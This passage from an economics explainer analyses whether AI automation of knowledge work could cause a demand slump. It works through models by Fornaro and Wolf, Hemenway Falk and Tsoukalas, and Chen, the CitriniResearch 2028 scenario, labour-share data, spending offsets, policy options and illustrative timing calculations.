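Output falls by 7 percent. Owners still receive $40, so workers bear the whole loss and their income drops from $60 to $53. The equations also imply that employment falls by about 13 percent, because firms produce less and need fewer workers per unit of output.

The result depends heavily on owners' spending and investment staying at $40. If they rose to $43, demand would not fall and output would stay at $100. Fornaro and Wolf argue that economic policy could decide whether AI leads to a slump or a boom.

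### What it costs to turn the slump into a boom

If the central bank instead sets interest rates to keep everyone in work, output in the model eventually rises by 10 percent, from $100 to $110. Workers then receive 57 percent of that, or about $63, slightly more than the $60 they started with. This gain takes time because their share of income falls early on, while most of the extra output arrives only as firms build new machines.

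The first of this policy's two drawbacks is inflation. Automation reduces the demand for labour, so real pay has to fall at first if firms are to employ everyone. Employers rarely cut pay in dollars, so real pay falls through higher prices. In the model, if the whole shift happened at once and dollar pay did not move, prices would rise once by about 4.6 percent. A central bank that tolerated no extra inflation would have to accept unemployment in the early years. AI does eventually lower prices in the model by raising productivity, as many people expect, but only after the early rise.

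An advance in AI can also cause a boom for some years and then a slump, if the central bank can't cut interest rates far enough. The interest rate that keeps everyone in work rises at first, because firms borrow heavily to invest. Once the investment boom ends, that rate has to fall below its starting level to make up for workers' weaker spending. In a version of the model where bonds initially pay 0.5 percent above inflation, the required rate drops below zero, and the central bank can't cut that far. Output then stays below what the economy could produce, and investment falls as well.

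Fornaro and Wolf find that subsidizing employers' wage bills would ease both problems. But their model has no foreign trade and only one type of worker, and everyone in it foresees the future correctly.

### Why firms would not hold back

Firms may keep cutting jobs even if they can see that they will lose customers as a result. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why. A firm that cuts a job keeps the whole saving but shares the resulting loss of sales with all the other firms in its market.

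In a simple example, two firms share a market equally. Each has ten workers on $50,000 a year and makes a profit of $400,000. AI can do each job for $30,000, which saves the firm $20,000. Workers who lose their jobs replace 20 percent of the lost pay, and workers spend 75 percent of their income in this market. Each lay-off therefore reduces the market's sales by 0.75 × 0.80 × $50,000, or $30,000, split equally between the two firms at $15,000 each.

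| | Firm B keeps its staff | Firm B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps its staff | A earns $400,000, B earns $400,000 | A earns $250,000, B earns $450,000 |
| Firm A replaces its staff | A earns $450,000, B earns $250,000 | A earns $300,000, B earns $300,000 |

Each firm earns $50,000 more by replacing its staff, whatever the other does, so both do it and earn $300,000 instead of $400,000. A mutual promise to keep staff would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it. With 100 firms in the market, each would bear only $300 of the $30,000 in lost sales, so the incentive to replace staff would be even stronger.

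In general, if a lay-off saves a firm s and reduces the combined sales of the N firms in its market by ℓ, the firm gains from cutting the job when s is greater than ℓ/N. When all the firms cut jobs, their profits fall only if s is also less than ℓ. If AI cost $15,000 per job in the example, s would be $35,000, and both firms would earn $450,000 after replacing their staff.

Some jobs are harder to automate than others, so Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include a cost that rises as a firm automates more of its work. Firms still automate more than would maximise their joint profit. The excess is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, where k measures how steeply that cost rises. In one illustration with many competing firms, they automate twice as much as would maximise joint profit. A tax equal to the harm done to rivals, $15,000 per job in the two-firm example, would remove the excess.

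The argument is more convincing for one industry than for a whole economy. In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the market, and the money paid for AI leaves it. In the economy as a whole, AI suppliers and shareholders buy things too. Firms over-automate less in an extension of the model where owners spend some of their profits. Each firm in the basic model also sells a fixed quantity, so weaker demand lowers prices and profits. The model gives good reason to think that competing firms may automate too much, but it doesn't show that output would fall.

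### When falling demand feeds on itself

Weak sales could also push firms to automate more, which would weaken sales further. How far the labour share falls depends on how large each round is compared with the one before. Suppose automation takes 1 percentage point off the labour share, and the loss of sales leads firms to take off another half point. If each round continues to be half the size of the last, the next takes off a quarter of a point and the total approaches 2 points. If each round were larger than the last, the labour share would keep falling.

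Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, writes this as an equation for the labour share:

change in labour share = new human tasks − direct automation − extra automation caused by weak sales

The model has three possible outcomes. If new tasks outweigh direct automation, labour's share of income holds steady or rises. If AI improves at a moderate pace, the share falls and settles at a lower level. If AI improves faster than a threshold rate, the share falls toward zero unless the government acts. The threshold is higher when new tasks appear faster.

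Chen expects an outsized effect on spending because many of the professionals most exposed to AI are in the top fifth of earners, who account for an estimated 47 to 65 percent of consumption. Economists dispute the upper end of that range, and many exposed workers earn far less than the top fifth.

The runaway case is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. Chen assumes that some tasks will always need people and that firms will never automate everything they could, so AI ends up doing about half of all tasks and people would still be paid to do the rest. The condition that separates the stable case from the runaway one also conflicts with Chen's text. The text describes strong displacement as a source of instability, but in the printed formula it makes the economy more stable. Chen describes the work as a stress test, not a forecast. Its three outcomes are a useful way to sort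 the possibilities, but the threshold can't show how close an economy is to a spiral.

### When a shock to one sector spreads to others

The best-known theory of how trouble in one sector reduces demand in others comes from *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19* (2022). Guerrieri, Lorenzoni, Straub and Werning asked when closing part of an economy would cause a shortage of demand in the part that stayed open.

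Suppose restaurants and shops each pay their workers $50, and all workers spend half their pay in each sector. Then the restaurants close. Restaurant workers lose their $50 and, if they have no savings, stop spending $25 in shops. Shop workers still have their pay but can't spend $25 of it on meals. If they spend that $25 in shops instead, total shop sales stay the same. If they save it until the restaurants reopen, shops lose half their sales and start laying people off.

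The damage spreads if people would rather postpone spending than buy something else, and it spreads more easily if the workers who lose their pay can't borrow. Guerrieri and colleagues found that a complete shutdown of half the economy can have this effect, whereas a shock of the same total size that halves every sector does not.

This only partly fits the automation of knowledge work. The lost pay would be concentrated in one group and, like the cooks, some of its members would have little to fall back on. But AI does not close offices, so a builder can still buy insurance or legal advice, probably at a lower price, and has no reason to save the money and wait. The pay that workers lose also goes to shareholders and AI suppliers rather than disappearing.

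A lack of good substitutes also has opposite effects in the two cases. When restaurants close, demand for other things falls if nothing else can replace a meal out. When office services become cheap, the same lack of substitutes helps physical work, as in Korinek and colleagues' model. The pandemic theory supports the idea that concentrated pay losses can spread, but it does not imply that cheaper office work would cause a slump.

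### The 2028 scenario and its critics

CitriniResearch's memo from June 2028 combines a spiral of lay-offs and falling sales with a financial crisis.

| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | AI lay-offs begin, and profits and share prices rise |
| October 2026 | Job openings fall below 5.5 million, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
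| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000, and software companies begin to default on loans |
| November 2027 | Share prices crash, and regulators tighten the rules for life insurers that hold such loans |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, and San Francisco home values are 11 percent lower than a year earlier |

In the story, a financial crisis makes the loss of pay more damaging. Investment funds have lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. AI lets customers build their own software or demand discounts, and the borrowers default. Life insurers hold many of the loans, so household savings are at risk. Well-paid office workers also have large mortgages, which they struggle to repay on lower incomes. Chen traces a similar route through private loans and mortgages, but neither Fornaro and Wolf nor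 Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include financial crises in their models.

The 10.2 percent is part of the story and doesn't come from a model. Some of the essay's other numbers don't fit together. CitriniResearch writes that a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment reduces discretionary spending by 3 to 4 percent, and that white-collar workers account for about 75 percent of that spending. If 2 percent of them stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by only 1.5 percent, assuming they had spent as much as their colleagues. The rest of the fall would have to come from people who cut back out of fear while still employed. The story includes this fear but doesn't estimate its effect on spending.

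Critics of the essay have objected most to its claim that the spiral has no natural brake. Falling wages are one possible brake, because a firm saves less by replacing workers whose pay has dropped. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that this makes firms slower to start automating but doesn't remove the incentive to automate too much. If pay fell almost to the cost of AI, lay-offs would stop, but workers would have little to spend. In CitriniResearch's own example, an AI agent does the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month, so even a large pay cut would leave the firm with a reason to replace the manager.

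CitriniResearch also argues that cutting interest rates can't repair the damage, because the cause is AI, not expensive credit. There is good reason to doubt this from Fornaro and Wolf's model, in which automation causes a slump but the central bank can restore full employment as long as interest rates are above their lower limit. CitriniResearch's argument is stronger if rates have already reached that limit, or if a banking crisis stops lower rates from reaching borrowers.

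Bloch (2026), in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom*, responds with an opposing scenario in which unemployment is 3.1 percent on the same day in 2028. He argues that the pessimists' assumptions have failed every test for two centuries. His warning about past errors is fair, but his scenario is also hypothetical, so it can't show whether the pessimistic one is wrong.

By late 2026, unemployment was 4.0 percent and the economy had not followed the timetable in CitriniResearch's scenario. In that scenario, real wages fall for most of 2026 for both office and manual workers, but real hourly pay rose by 1.0 percent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). For unemployment to reach the scenario's 10.2 percent by June 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by more than half a million a month, starting immediately.

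### The record low in the labour share

The official labour share fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It measures workers' pay and benefits as a share of the output of nonfarm businesses, which produce about three-quarters of US output.

| Period | Labour share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1960 (the peak) | 66.2% | Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* |
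| 1980s average | 62.4% | S&P Global (2026) |
| 1990s average | 61.7% | S&P Global |
| Average since the start of 2020 | 55.5% | S&P Global |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had earlier published an even lower figure, 52.8 percent, for the second quarter. It then revised its data back to 2021, raising that figure to about 53.4 percent and leaving the third quarter as the record low. Another measure, which compares pay and benefits with the income of the whole economy, was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). The levels differ because the measures cover different things, but both are at or near record lows.

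Most of the decline in labor's share of US national income happened before generative AI existed. The share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to a speech by the Federal Reserve's Barr reported in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics lists technological change, the rise of dominant "superstar" firms and higher profit margins among the possible causes, and GDN Online adds weaker unions and globalisation. Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick, cited in Platypus Economics' *No, the K-shaped economy isn't over*, found that about a third of the decline comes from how income is classified, because business owners report their earnings as profits instead of wages and firms have changed their legal form.

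AI doesn't seem to explain much of the latest fall in the labour share either. The share dropped by about 0.9 percentage points in the year to the third quarter, on the index in *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's FRED data service. If AI had replaced a lot of labour, output per hour should have grown unusually fast, but it grew by 2.1 percent, close to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947. Workers' share fell mainly because prices rose faster than labour costs. Labour costs per unit of output rose by 2.4 percent, while the figures imply that firms' prices rose by about 4 percent. AI may have contributed a little, since productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous 12 years, but we can't tell how much from the labour share alone.

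Workers still had more to spend than a year earlier. Real hourly pay and hours worked both rose, so their total real pay grew by about 1.2 percent.

These figures also provide a rough check on Fornaro and Wolf's model. Since 2017 the labour share has fallen by about 3.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 3 points that cause a 7 percent slump in the model when the central bank does not respond. No such slump is visible in late 2026. Either other spending made up the difference or interest rates adjusted enough, which is also possible in the model. A faster fall would be harder to offset. In the CitriniResearch story, the share is 46 percent by mid-2028. To reach that level from the latest official figure, it would have to fall by about 1 point every quarter, roughly as much as it fell in the whole of the past year.

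### If physical jobs kept growing

Growth in physical and in-person jobs would weaken all of these mechanisms, though few of the authors distinguish such jobs from knowledge work.

| Source | Does it separate knowledge work from other work? | Effect of growth in physical jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Fornaro and Wolf | No | If the labour share fell by 1 point instead of 3, output would fall by 2.4% instead of 7% |
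| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | No | In the two-firm example, replacing staff would raise both firms' profits once displaced workers recovered 47% of their pay |
| Chen | Only in a remark that physical sectors may gain from AI | More new human tasks, so a spiral becomes less likely |
| Imas | Only through the two goods on the island | Output keeps rising while one of the goods still needs workers |
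| Guerrieri and colleagues | Two sectors, but not these two | New jobs in the open sector would replace some of the lost pay |
| CitriniResearch | Yes, in the story | Openings in building, health care and trades hold steady, but pay there falls |

The accountant who moved from a $90,000 job to a $50,000 one recovers 56 percent of the old salary, which is above the 47 percent mark in the two-firm example. While on benefits, the accountant recovers only 26 percent. The average share of salary recovered would therefore depend on how many people found work, and the workers would be worse off in either case.

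Korinek and colleagues model office and physical work separately but leave out the possibility that demand falls short. Their scenarios can still show how much people other than workers would have to buy. Suppose output would be $100 without AI, and workers would earn $60 and spend it all. In each scenario, higher pay in physical jobs keeps workers' total pay at about $60, but output is larger, so others have to buy the extra output.

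| Scenario for 2030 | Output | Workers' pay | Spending needed from everyone else | Increase from $40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | $101.60 | $60.40 | $41.20 | 3% |
| Middle | $108.30 | $60.80 | $47.50 | 19% |
| Extreme | $132.40 | $60.30 | $72.10 | 80% |

In the extreme scenario, owners, investing firms, government and foreign buyers together would have to spend 80 percent more than the $40 they would spend without AI. If they still spent only $40, firms could not sell the extra output and would need fewer workers to produce what they could sell. Builders and carers could then lose work and pay as well, even though no machine could do their jobs.

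## What could keep total spending up

When office workers lose pay, spending could rise elsewhere, from firms investing in AI, shareholders and the government. Lower prices could also let households buy more with less money. In late 2026, AI investment and share prices are very high, but both could fall quickly. Government support is steadier, though unemployment benefit replaces little of a professional's salary.

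### Investment in data centres

Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the US spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. According to Columbia Business School, Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the whole buildout could average 2.8 percent of GDP, more than the railway boom at its peak.

PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) puts AI's share of US growth at about a third. The newsletter The Overshoot calculates that capital spending by the five biggest cloud companies added about 1 percentage point to the 6 percent growth in nominal GDP in the year to early 2026. But that figure counts everything the companies bought, including equipment made abroad.

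If a firm buys a $100,000 server from Taiwan, US investment rises by $100,000, but statisticians subtract the same amount as imports because the server wasn't made in the United States, so GDP does not change. Furman assumes that 75 percent of the extra spending goes on imports, with an import share of about 90 percent for computers and 10 percent for construction. In the third quarter of 2026, AI investment and AI-related imports were about equal, so they largely cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found that the boom also raised demand much more than GDP in 2025.

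Furman estimated the total effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. He counted only spending above its 2015–22 trend, which had reached 1.3 percent of GDP. In the model, this extra spending made GDP about 0.3 percent higher by the third quarter of 2026 and unemployment about 0.1 percentage points lower. The estimate excludes software, so the true effect may be somewhat larger.

The effect is also small because the economy is already close to full employment, so the central bank raises interest rates, which reduces home building. If AI put many office workers out of work, the central bank would have less reason to raise rates, and the same investment would add more to output.

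The boom creates few manual jobs for its size. Furman's import shares imply that construction makes up about a sixth of the extra spending, or roughly $70 billion a year. If one construction job requires $250,000 of spending, including materials, that pays for about 280,000 jobs, or 2 percent of employment in construction, repair and farming. Power stations and grid connections add some more jobs, especially for electricians.

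Many of these workers would otherwise have been building something else. Furman reports that construction of non-residential buildings other than data centres and power plants fell by 13 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs, and factory building fell by 22 percent. Baker (2026) adds in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters and that businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers.

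Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. If data-centre spending goes from $600 billion to $840 billion and stays there, it adds to growth in the first year but not in the second. If it then drops back to $600 billion, the fall subtracts as much from growth as the rise added. In Furman's simulation, an end to both the building boom and the AI gains in share prices takes about half a percentage point off growth in the first year and a quarter point in the second, which is well short of a recession.

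Debt could make the fall worse. New York Fed economist Simone Lenzu explains in *AI’s Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) that the large AI companies used to fund investment from their earnings, but raised over $100 billion of new debt after their spending overtook their cash flow in late 2025. Insurers, pension funds and asset managers hold much of the debt behind the AI buildout, in several forms that could all lose value at once.

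If AI fell short of investors' expectations, data centre construction would slow, but firms would also replace office workers more slowly. It would be more dangerous if AI worked well and the data centres were finished, because firms would keep replacing office staff while builders and electricians lost work too.

### Profits and share prices

Part of the pay that firms save becomes profit. Corporate earnings rose by 23 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to $4.42 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026). Some profit reaches shareholders as dividends and some raises the value of their shares, and both encourage them to spend.

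The second effect is the wealth effect, in which people spend more when their shares rise in value. Bivens's *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending* uses an estimate of about 2 cents of extra yearly spending for each dollar of share wealth. Even at that rate, higher profits can add substantially to spending, because shares are worth many times a year's profit. If firms saved $100 billion a year in pay, they would keep $79 billion after the 21 percent federal corporate tax. If investors valued those profits at 19 times a year's earnings, the market-wide ratio that Zandi of Moody's gives, shares would rise by $1.5 trillion and their owners would spend $30 billion more a year.

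By this estimate, about 30 cents of each dollar that moves from pay to profit is spent, while workers might have spent 60 cents or more. Even 30 cents is optimistic, because share prices reflect expected profits. If they already include the savings from replacing office staff, they won't rise again when companies make those savings.

Few of the gains go to people who have lost pay. Pringle reports that the top fifth of households by income hold almost 90 percent of company shares and mutual funds. By Moody's disputed method, their spending grew 4 percent after inflation in the year to early 2026, while everyone else's did not grow.

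Research at the New York Fed links the spending of richer households to their financial assets. Axios' *NY Fed confirms economy's K-shaped dynamics* (2026) reports that real retail spending rose by about 7.6 percent from January 2023 to March 2026 among households earning more than $125,000, about 3 percent among middle-income households and just over 1 percent among those earning less than $40,000. Differences in wage growth don't explain the gap well. Liberty Street Economics' *Explaining the K‑Shaped Economy* (2026) finds that wealth grew most for high-income households over this period. The researchers warn that retail spending could be vulnerable to a fall in financial markets.

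This dependence may not be new. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics argues that the wealthiest households have accounted for about 40 percent of consumer spending for 25 years. Both findings can be true because the New York Fed measured growth in retail spending, while Pantheon measured the level of all spending.

Wage growth alone can't explain how fast consumption is growing. Baker calculates that the national wage bill rose by only 0.6 percent after inflation in the year to the third quarter, a little less than would be expected from the productivity statistics. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8 percent in that quarter, and he attributes the difference mainly to rising share prices and partly to people saving less. In Furman's simulation, adding the stock market boom to the building boom doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6 percent, and the two booms together lower unemployment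 by 0.3 percentage points.

A fall in share prices would therefore remove a source of spending about as large as data-centre investment, possibly within weeks. Bivens estimates that a $10 trillion fall would cut consumer spending by about $200 billion a year. Falling share prices could also reduce employment directly. The investment firm PIMCO cites research suggesting that companies change employment by about 1 percent for every 10 percent change in their share price.

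### Lower prices

If AI makes office services cheaper and firms pass the savings on, customers have more money to spend on other things. How much they save depends on what they normally buy. Suppose a household spends $300 a month on tax advice, software and similar services, and $3,000 on housing, food and care. If AI halves the price of the services, the household saves $150 a month. A 5 percent rise in the price of housing, food and care would cancel out that saving.

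Such a rise is quite likely if the cushioning argument is right. In the 2030 scenarios by Korinek and colleagues, pay for physical work goes up, and higher pay for carers and builders makes care and repairs more expensive. Lower prices also don't reduce a fixed mortgage payment.

Office work is also part of the cost of many physical services. If administration makes up a fifth of a care home's costs and AI halves it, the home could charge 10 percent less. But its owners would keep the saving unless they had to compete for residents.

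So far, AI has mostly pushed prices up. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that demand from data centres has raised memory chip prices, that software prices have also risen, and that these effects are large enough to lift overall inflation. According to an analyst cited by Advisor Perspectives (2026), computer software and accessories make up slightly more than 1 percent of a core price index but caused about 18 percent of its average monthly rise in the five months to April. Prices of computers and related equipment, which had fallen for decades, rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter.

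Lenzu argues that AI lowers inflation only when it raises productivity faster than it raises adoption costs. Consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Income and Outlays, October 2026*. AI is only one cause, since war has also driven up energy prices. But households can't yet count on lower prices to make up for lost pay.

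### Unemployment benefit and taxes

Unemployment benefit was designed for short gaps between jobs and for people on ordinary wages. In the table, as in the earlier example of the accountant, it is assumed to replace half of earnings up to $450 a week for 26 weeks.

| Previous salary | Pay replaced while benefit lasts | Pay replaced over a full year without work |
|---|---|---|
| $46,800 | 50% | 25% |
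| $60,000 | 39% | 20% |
| $90,000 | 26% | 13% |
| $180,000 | 13% | 7% |

Unemployment benefits therefore protect clerks much better than managers. States with higher caps replace more of a high earner's pay. With a weekly cap of $1,000, someone who had earned $90,000 a year would receive half of that pay. But even generous benefits normally stop when someone takes a full-time job, however badly it pays. Wage insurance, which Amodei has called for, would cover part of the difference between the old and new pay. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (Litan, 2026) calculates the cost of another form of support for displaced workers.

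A lower tax bill offsets more of a professional's lost pay than benefits do. When the accountant moves from a $90,000 job to a $50,000 one, pay falls by $40,000 but take-home pay falls by only $26,400. The other $13,600, or 34 cents of each lost dollar, is tax that the government no longer receives. This protection needs no new law and lasts as long as pay stays lower.

The fall in tax on lost wages supports total spending only if the government borrows to replace the revenue. If a dollar of lost wages becomes company profit, federal corporate tax recovers up to 21 of the 34 cents of lost revenue, and shareholders' taxes on dividends and capital gains add to that. Corporate tax recovers less in years when companies can deduct large purchases of equipment. A government that relies on taxing wages would therefore lose revenue even if national income stayed the same.

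The federal government can borrow to cover a shortfall, but nearly every state has to balance its operating budget. State and local governments spend most of their money on education and health care, so any cuts they make would remove some of the in-person jobs that the cushioning argument relies on. Their budgets are already tight. Baker reports that their spending grew by only 1.0 percent in the past year, after 4.0 percent in 2024, and blames federal cutbacks for the slowdown.

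### Cash payments or public jobs

If automatic support proved too small, the government could send people money or hire them. Proposals for cash include a universal basic income, which pays everyone the same amount, and an "AI dividend" from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. Sperling (2026), who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, argues in *On AI* for full employment instead. He wants the government to use revenue from AI to create jobs in care, education and public services.

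Cash is quick and simple. It needs no supervisors or workplaces, and it reaches people who can't work because of illness or family duties. Recipients can also use it to retrain or to wait for a suitable job.

Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 275 million Americans aged 16 and over, however, would cost $3.3 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP and three-quarters of all corporate earnings. If AI had displaced four million people, they would receive only 1.5 percent of the money. Sperling fears that such a scheme would leave little for creating jobs. Paying only displaced workers would avoid this problem, but officials would have to decide whose jobs AI had taken.

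Sperling also argues that people want to contribute, that long unemployment damages health and family life, and that workers can demand better pay when employers compete for staff. His main precedent is the New Deal of the 1930s, when President Roosevelt chose public jobs although his aides had told him that cheques could cost much less. Sperling cites data showing that members of one programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived longer and earned 4.6 percent more over their lives. This is encouraging for young people who can't get a first job, but the corps recruited mainly unemployed young men, so it is weak evidence that public jobs would do the same for 50-year-old accountants.

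To illustrate the trade-off roughly, suppose a public care job pays $50,000 and costs $65,000 including benefits, equipment and supervision. Suppose also that people spend 60 percent of what they take home.

| $1 billion of public money | Cash of $25,000 each | Public care jobs |
|---|---|---|
| People supported | 40,000 | 15,400 |
| Care that the government buys | None | $1 billion |
| Extra household spending | $600 million | About $390 million |

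Public jobs add more to aggregate demand than cash payments do, because the care itself counts as output, but cash supports 2.6 times as many people. However, the national accounts value most public services at what they cost, so a useless job would add as much to measured output as a useful one. Families need good care, and some displaced office workers would be poor carers or teachers, or would need years of training first.

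Unlike cash payments, public jobs would also help people who already do physical and in-person work. With more openings available, fewer newcomers would compete for work in kitchens and delivery firms. Private care homes would have to match the public wage, which would benefit their staff but make care more expensive for families.

Cash payments seem better suited to a sudden shock, when speed matters most, and public jobs to a long shortage of work. Both need funding. A Senate bill, the *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (Office of Senator Mark Kelly, 2026), would make the AI industry fund training, paid work that carries a credential and a stronger safety net. A tax on AI profits reduces spending less than a tax on wages would, because owners would have saved some of the money.

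### A worked balance

Suppose AI displaces four million knowledge workers, roughly the fall in knowledge jobs in the middle scenario for 2030, and each earned $90,000. Half find physical or in-person work at $50,000, and the other half are out of work all year. Together they lose $260 billion in pay, or 0.8 percent of a GDP of about $33 trillion. They pay $70 billion less in tax and receive $23 billion in unemployment benefit. As before, households change their spending by 60 cents for each dollar gained or lost.

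Both columns below assume that the $260 billion becomes profit and consumer prices don't change. In the first, share prices already include half of that profit, so owners spend 15 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 30. AI investment also grows by another 0.5 percent of GDP, a quarter of it produced in the United States. In the second, shares lose $10 trillion in value and AI investment falls back to its old trend.

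| Change in yearly spending | AI boom continues | AI boom reverses |
|---|---|---|
| Lost pay | −$156 billion | −$156 billion |
| Lower taxes | +$42 billion | +$42 billion |
| Unemployment benefit | +$14 billion | +$14 billion |
| Share prices | +$39 billion | −$200 billion |
| AI investment | +$41 billion | −$107 billion |
| Total | −$20 billion | −$407 billion |
| Share of GDP | −0.1% | −1.2% |

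If the boom in shares and investment continues, the other forces nearly make up for the lost pay. If it reverses, the fall takes about three times as much out of the economy as the job losses do after taxes and benefits. The boom has to keep growing to offset a future loss, because its current spending is already part of today's GDP.

Physical and in-person jobs support total spending about as much as either part of the boom does. If none of the four million had found such jobs, spending would have fallen by another $36 billion, after accounting for taxes and benefits.

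These calculations leave out several effects. Lower interest rates would make the second case less severe, as they do in Furman's simulation, while job losses in restaurants and shops would make both cases worse. Unemployment benefit would run out before a second year. Worry about AI could outweigh all of these effects by leading households to save more. Households saved 4.1 percent of their disposable income in October, up from 3.6 percent in September, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). If worry about AI raised that rate by another percentage point, spending would fall by about $240 billion a year.

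Public care jobs could fill the gap in the first case fairly easily. On the cost assumptions above, that would take about 220,000 jobs, costing a total of $14 billion a year. The second case would need about 4.5 million jobs, more than the number of people AI had displaced.

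## How the length of the delay changes the outcome

A delay before machines take over physical work gives displaced office workers time to find other jobs. How much the delay lowers unemployment depends on how many of these workers employers can hire each year. If that number is small, many will still be out of work when physical jobs start to disappear.

### A timing example

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the effect of timing, and they are not a forecast. Suppose AI removes 20 million knowledge jobs over eight years, at a rate of 1, 2, 3, 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 million a year. That is about a fifth of all knowledge jobs, close to the loss in the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues but spread over more years. Robots then remove 20 million physical jobs at the same pace, roughly as many as production and transport provide today. Newly created jobs can take in a fixed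 number of people each year:

people out of work = last year's number + jobs lost − people re-employed

The result can't fall below zero, and it includes only unemployment above the normal level. With a five-year delay and 3 million people re-employed each year, everyone who loses a job in the first three years finds another. From the fourth year to the tenth, 4 million people lose their jobs each year, so the number out of work grows by 1 million a year and peaks at 7 million.

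| People re-employed each year | Peak with no delay | Peak with a 5-year delay | Peak with a 15-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 32 million | 27 million | 17 million |
| 2 million | 24 million | 16 million | 6 million |
| 3 million | 18 million | 7 million | 2 million |
| 4 million | 12 million | 0 | 0 |

In November, 6.9 million Americans were unemployed (Carbonaro, 2026, *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*). Another 18 million unemployed would raise the unemployment rate from 4 percent to almost 15 percent, while another 7 million would raise it to about 8 percent and another 2 million to about 5 percent.

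If employers can re-employ 4 million people a year, a five-year delay prevents any rise in unemployment, and extending it to fifteen years makes no difference. If they can re-employ only 1 million a year, 5 million former office workers are still unemployed when the robots arrive after fifteen years. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, jobs outside knowledge work grow by about 2.3 million a year, which is between the rates in the second and third rows.

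The pace of job loss matters just as much. If each group lost its 20 million jobs in four years instead of eight, and employers still re-employed 3 million people a year, the peak would be 28 million with no delay, 13 million with a five-year delay and 8 million with a fifteen-year delay.

The table's figures are probably too optimistic for the years after robots arrive, because many of the new jobs are in physical work. If re-employment drops from 3 million a year to 1 million when robots start to spread, the peak rises from 7 million to 20 million with a five-year delay, and from 2 million to 12 million with a fifteen-year delay.

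### What a delay can do for workers

A long delay spreads out the losses and makes retraining more worthwhile. Suppose a former bookkeeper could take a delivery job or become an apprentice electrician. The apprentice earns $15,000 a year less than the driver for four years and $15,000 a year more after qualifying, so the training pays for itself eight years after it starts. If robots took over electrical work after five years, the apprentice would have lost $45,000 by training, but if they took it over after fifteen, the apprentice would have gained $105,000. People have to decide whether to retrain without knowing how long the delay will last.

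Evidence on retraining is mixed. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes research on an important earlier US programme whose benefits faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete. Technical and health courses seem to raise pay more than sales or service courses, but many technical occupations are now among the most exposed to AI. The evidence for wage insurance is more encouraging, as research suggests that it raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade.

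A delay also gives governments time to set up wage insurance or public jobs before physical workers need them. But they might not use that time. Competition from Chinese imports built up over more than a decade, but Tawil writes that US policymakers failed to protect, retrain or compensate the affected workers effectively.

The most certain benefit of the delay is that most of the 61 million Americans in physical and in-person work would keep earning during it, even if no former office workers moved into those jobs.

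### What a delay can cost

A delay can draw people into jobs that machines will take over later. Suppose the 20 million displaced office workers all moved into physical and in-person work and spread evenly across it. Employment there would rise from 61 million to 81 million. If robots then removed 20 million of those jobs, about a quarter of the newcomers would lose a second job. The real share could be higher, because driving and warehouse work are quick to enter and are also where robots are most advanced. No past wave of automation provides a direct test of this.

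With a longer delay, the second job loss also comes later in life. An accountant who loses an office job at 45 would be 50 at the second loss if the delay is five years, and 60 if it is fifteen. Older displaced workers are less likely to find work again, although a 60-year-old has fewer years of pay left to lose.

National averages may hide job losses while only one group is affected. Knowledge workers hold about 63 percent of jobs. If 6 percent of them were unemployed and only 2 percent of other workers were, the national rate would be 4.5 percent, the same as in November 2025. Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise. A firm with eight senior staff on $100,000 and two juniors on $50,000 pays $90,000 on average. If it stops employing juniors, its average pay rises by 11 percent, to $100,000.

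The latest jobs figures show how hard such averages are to interpret. White-collar employment has been falling since 2023, yet *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who saw the November report as a sign of full employment, with few idle people left to hire.

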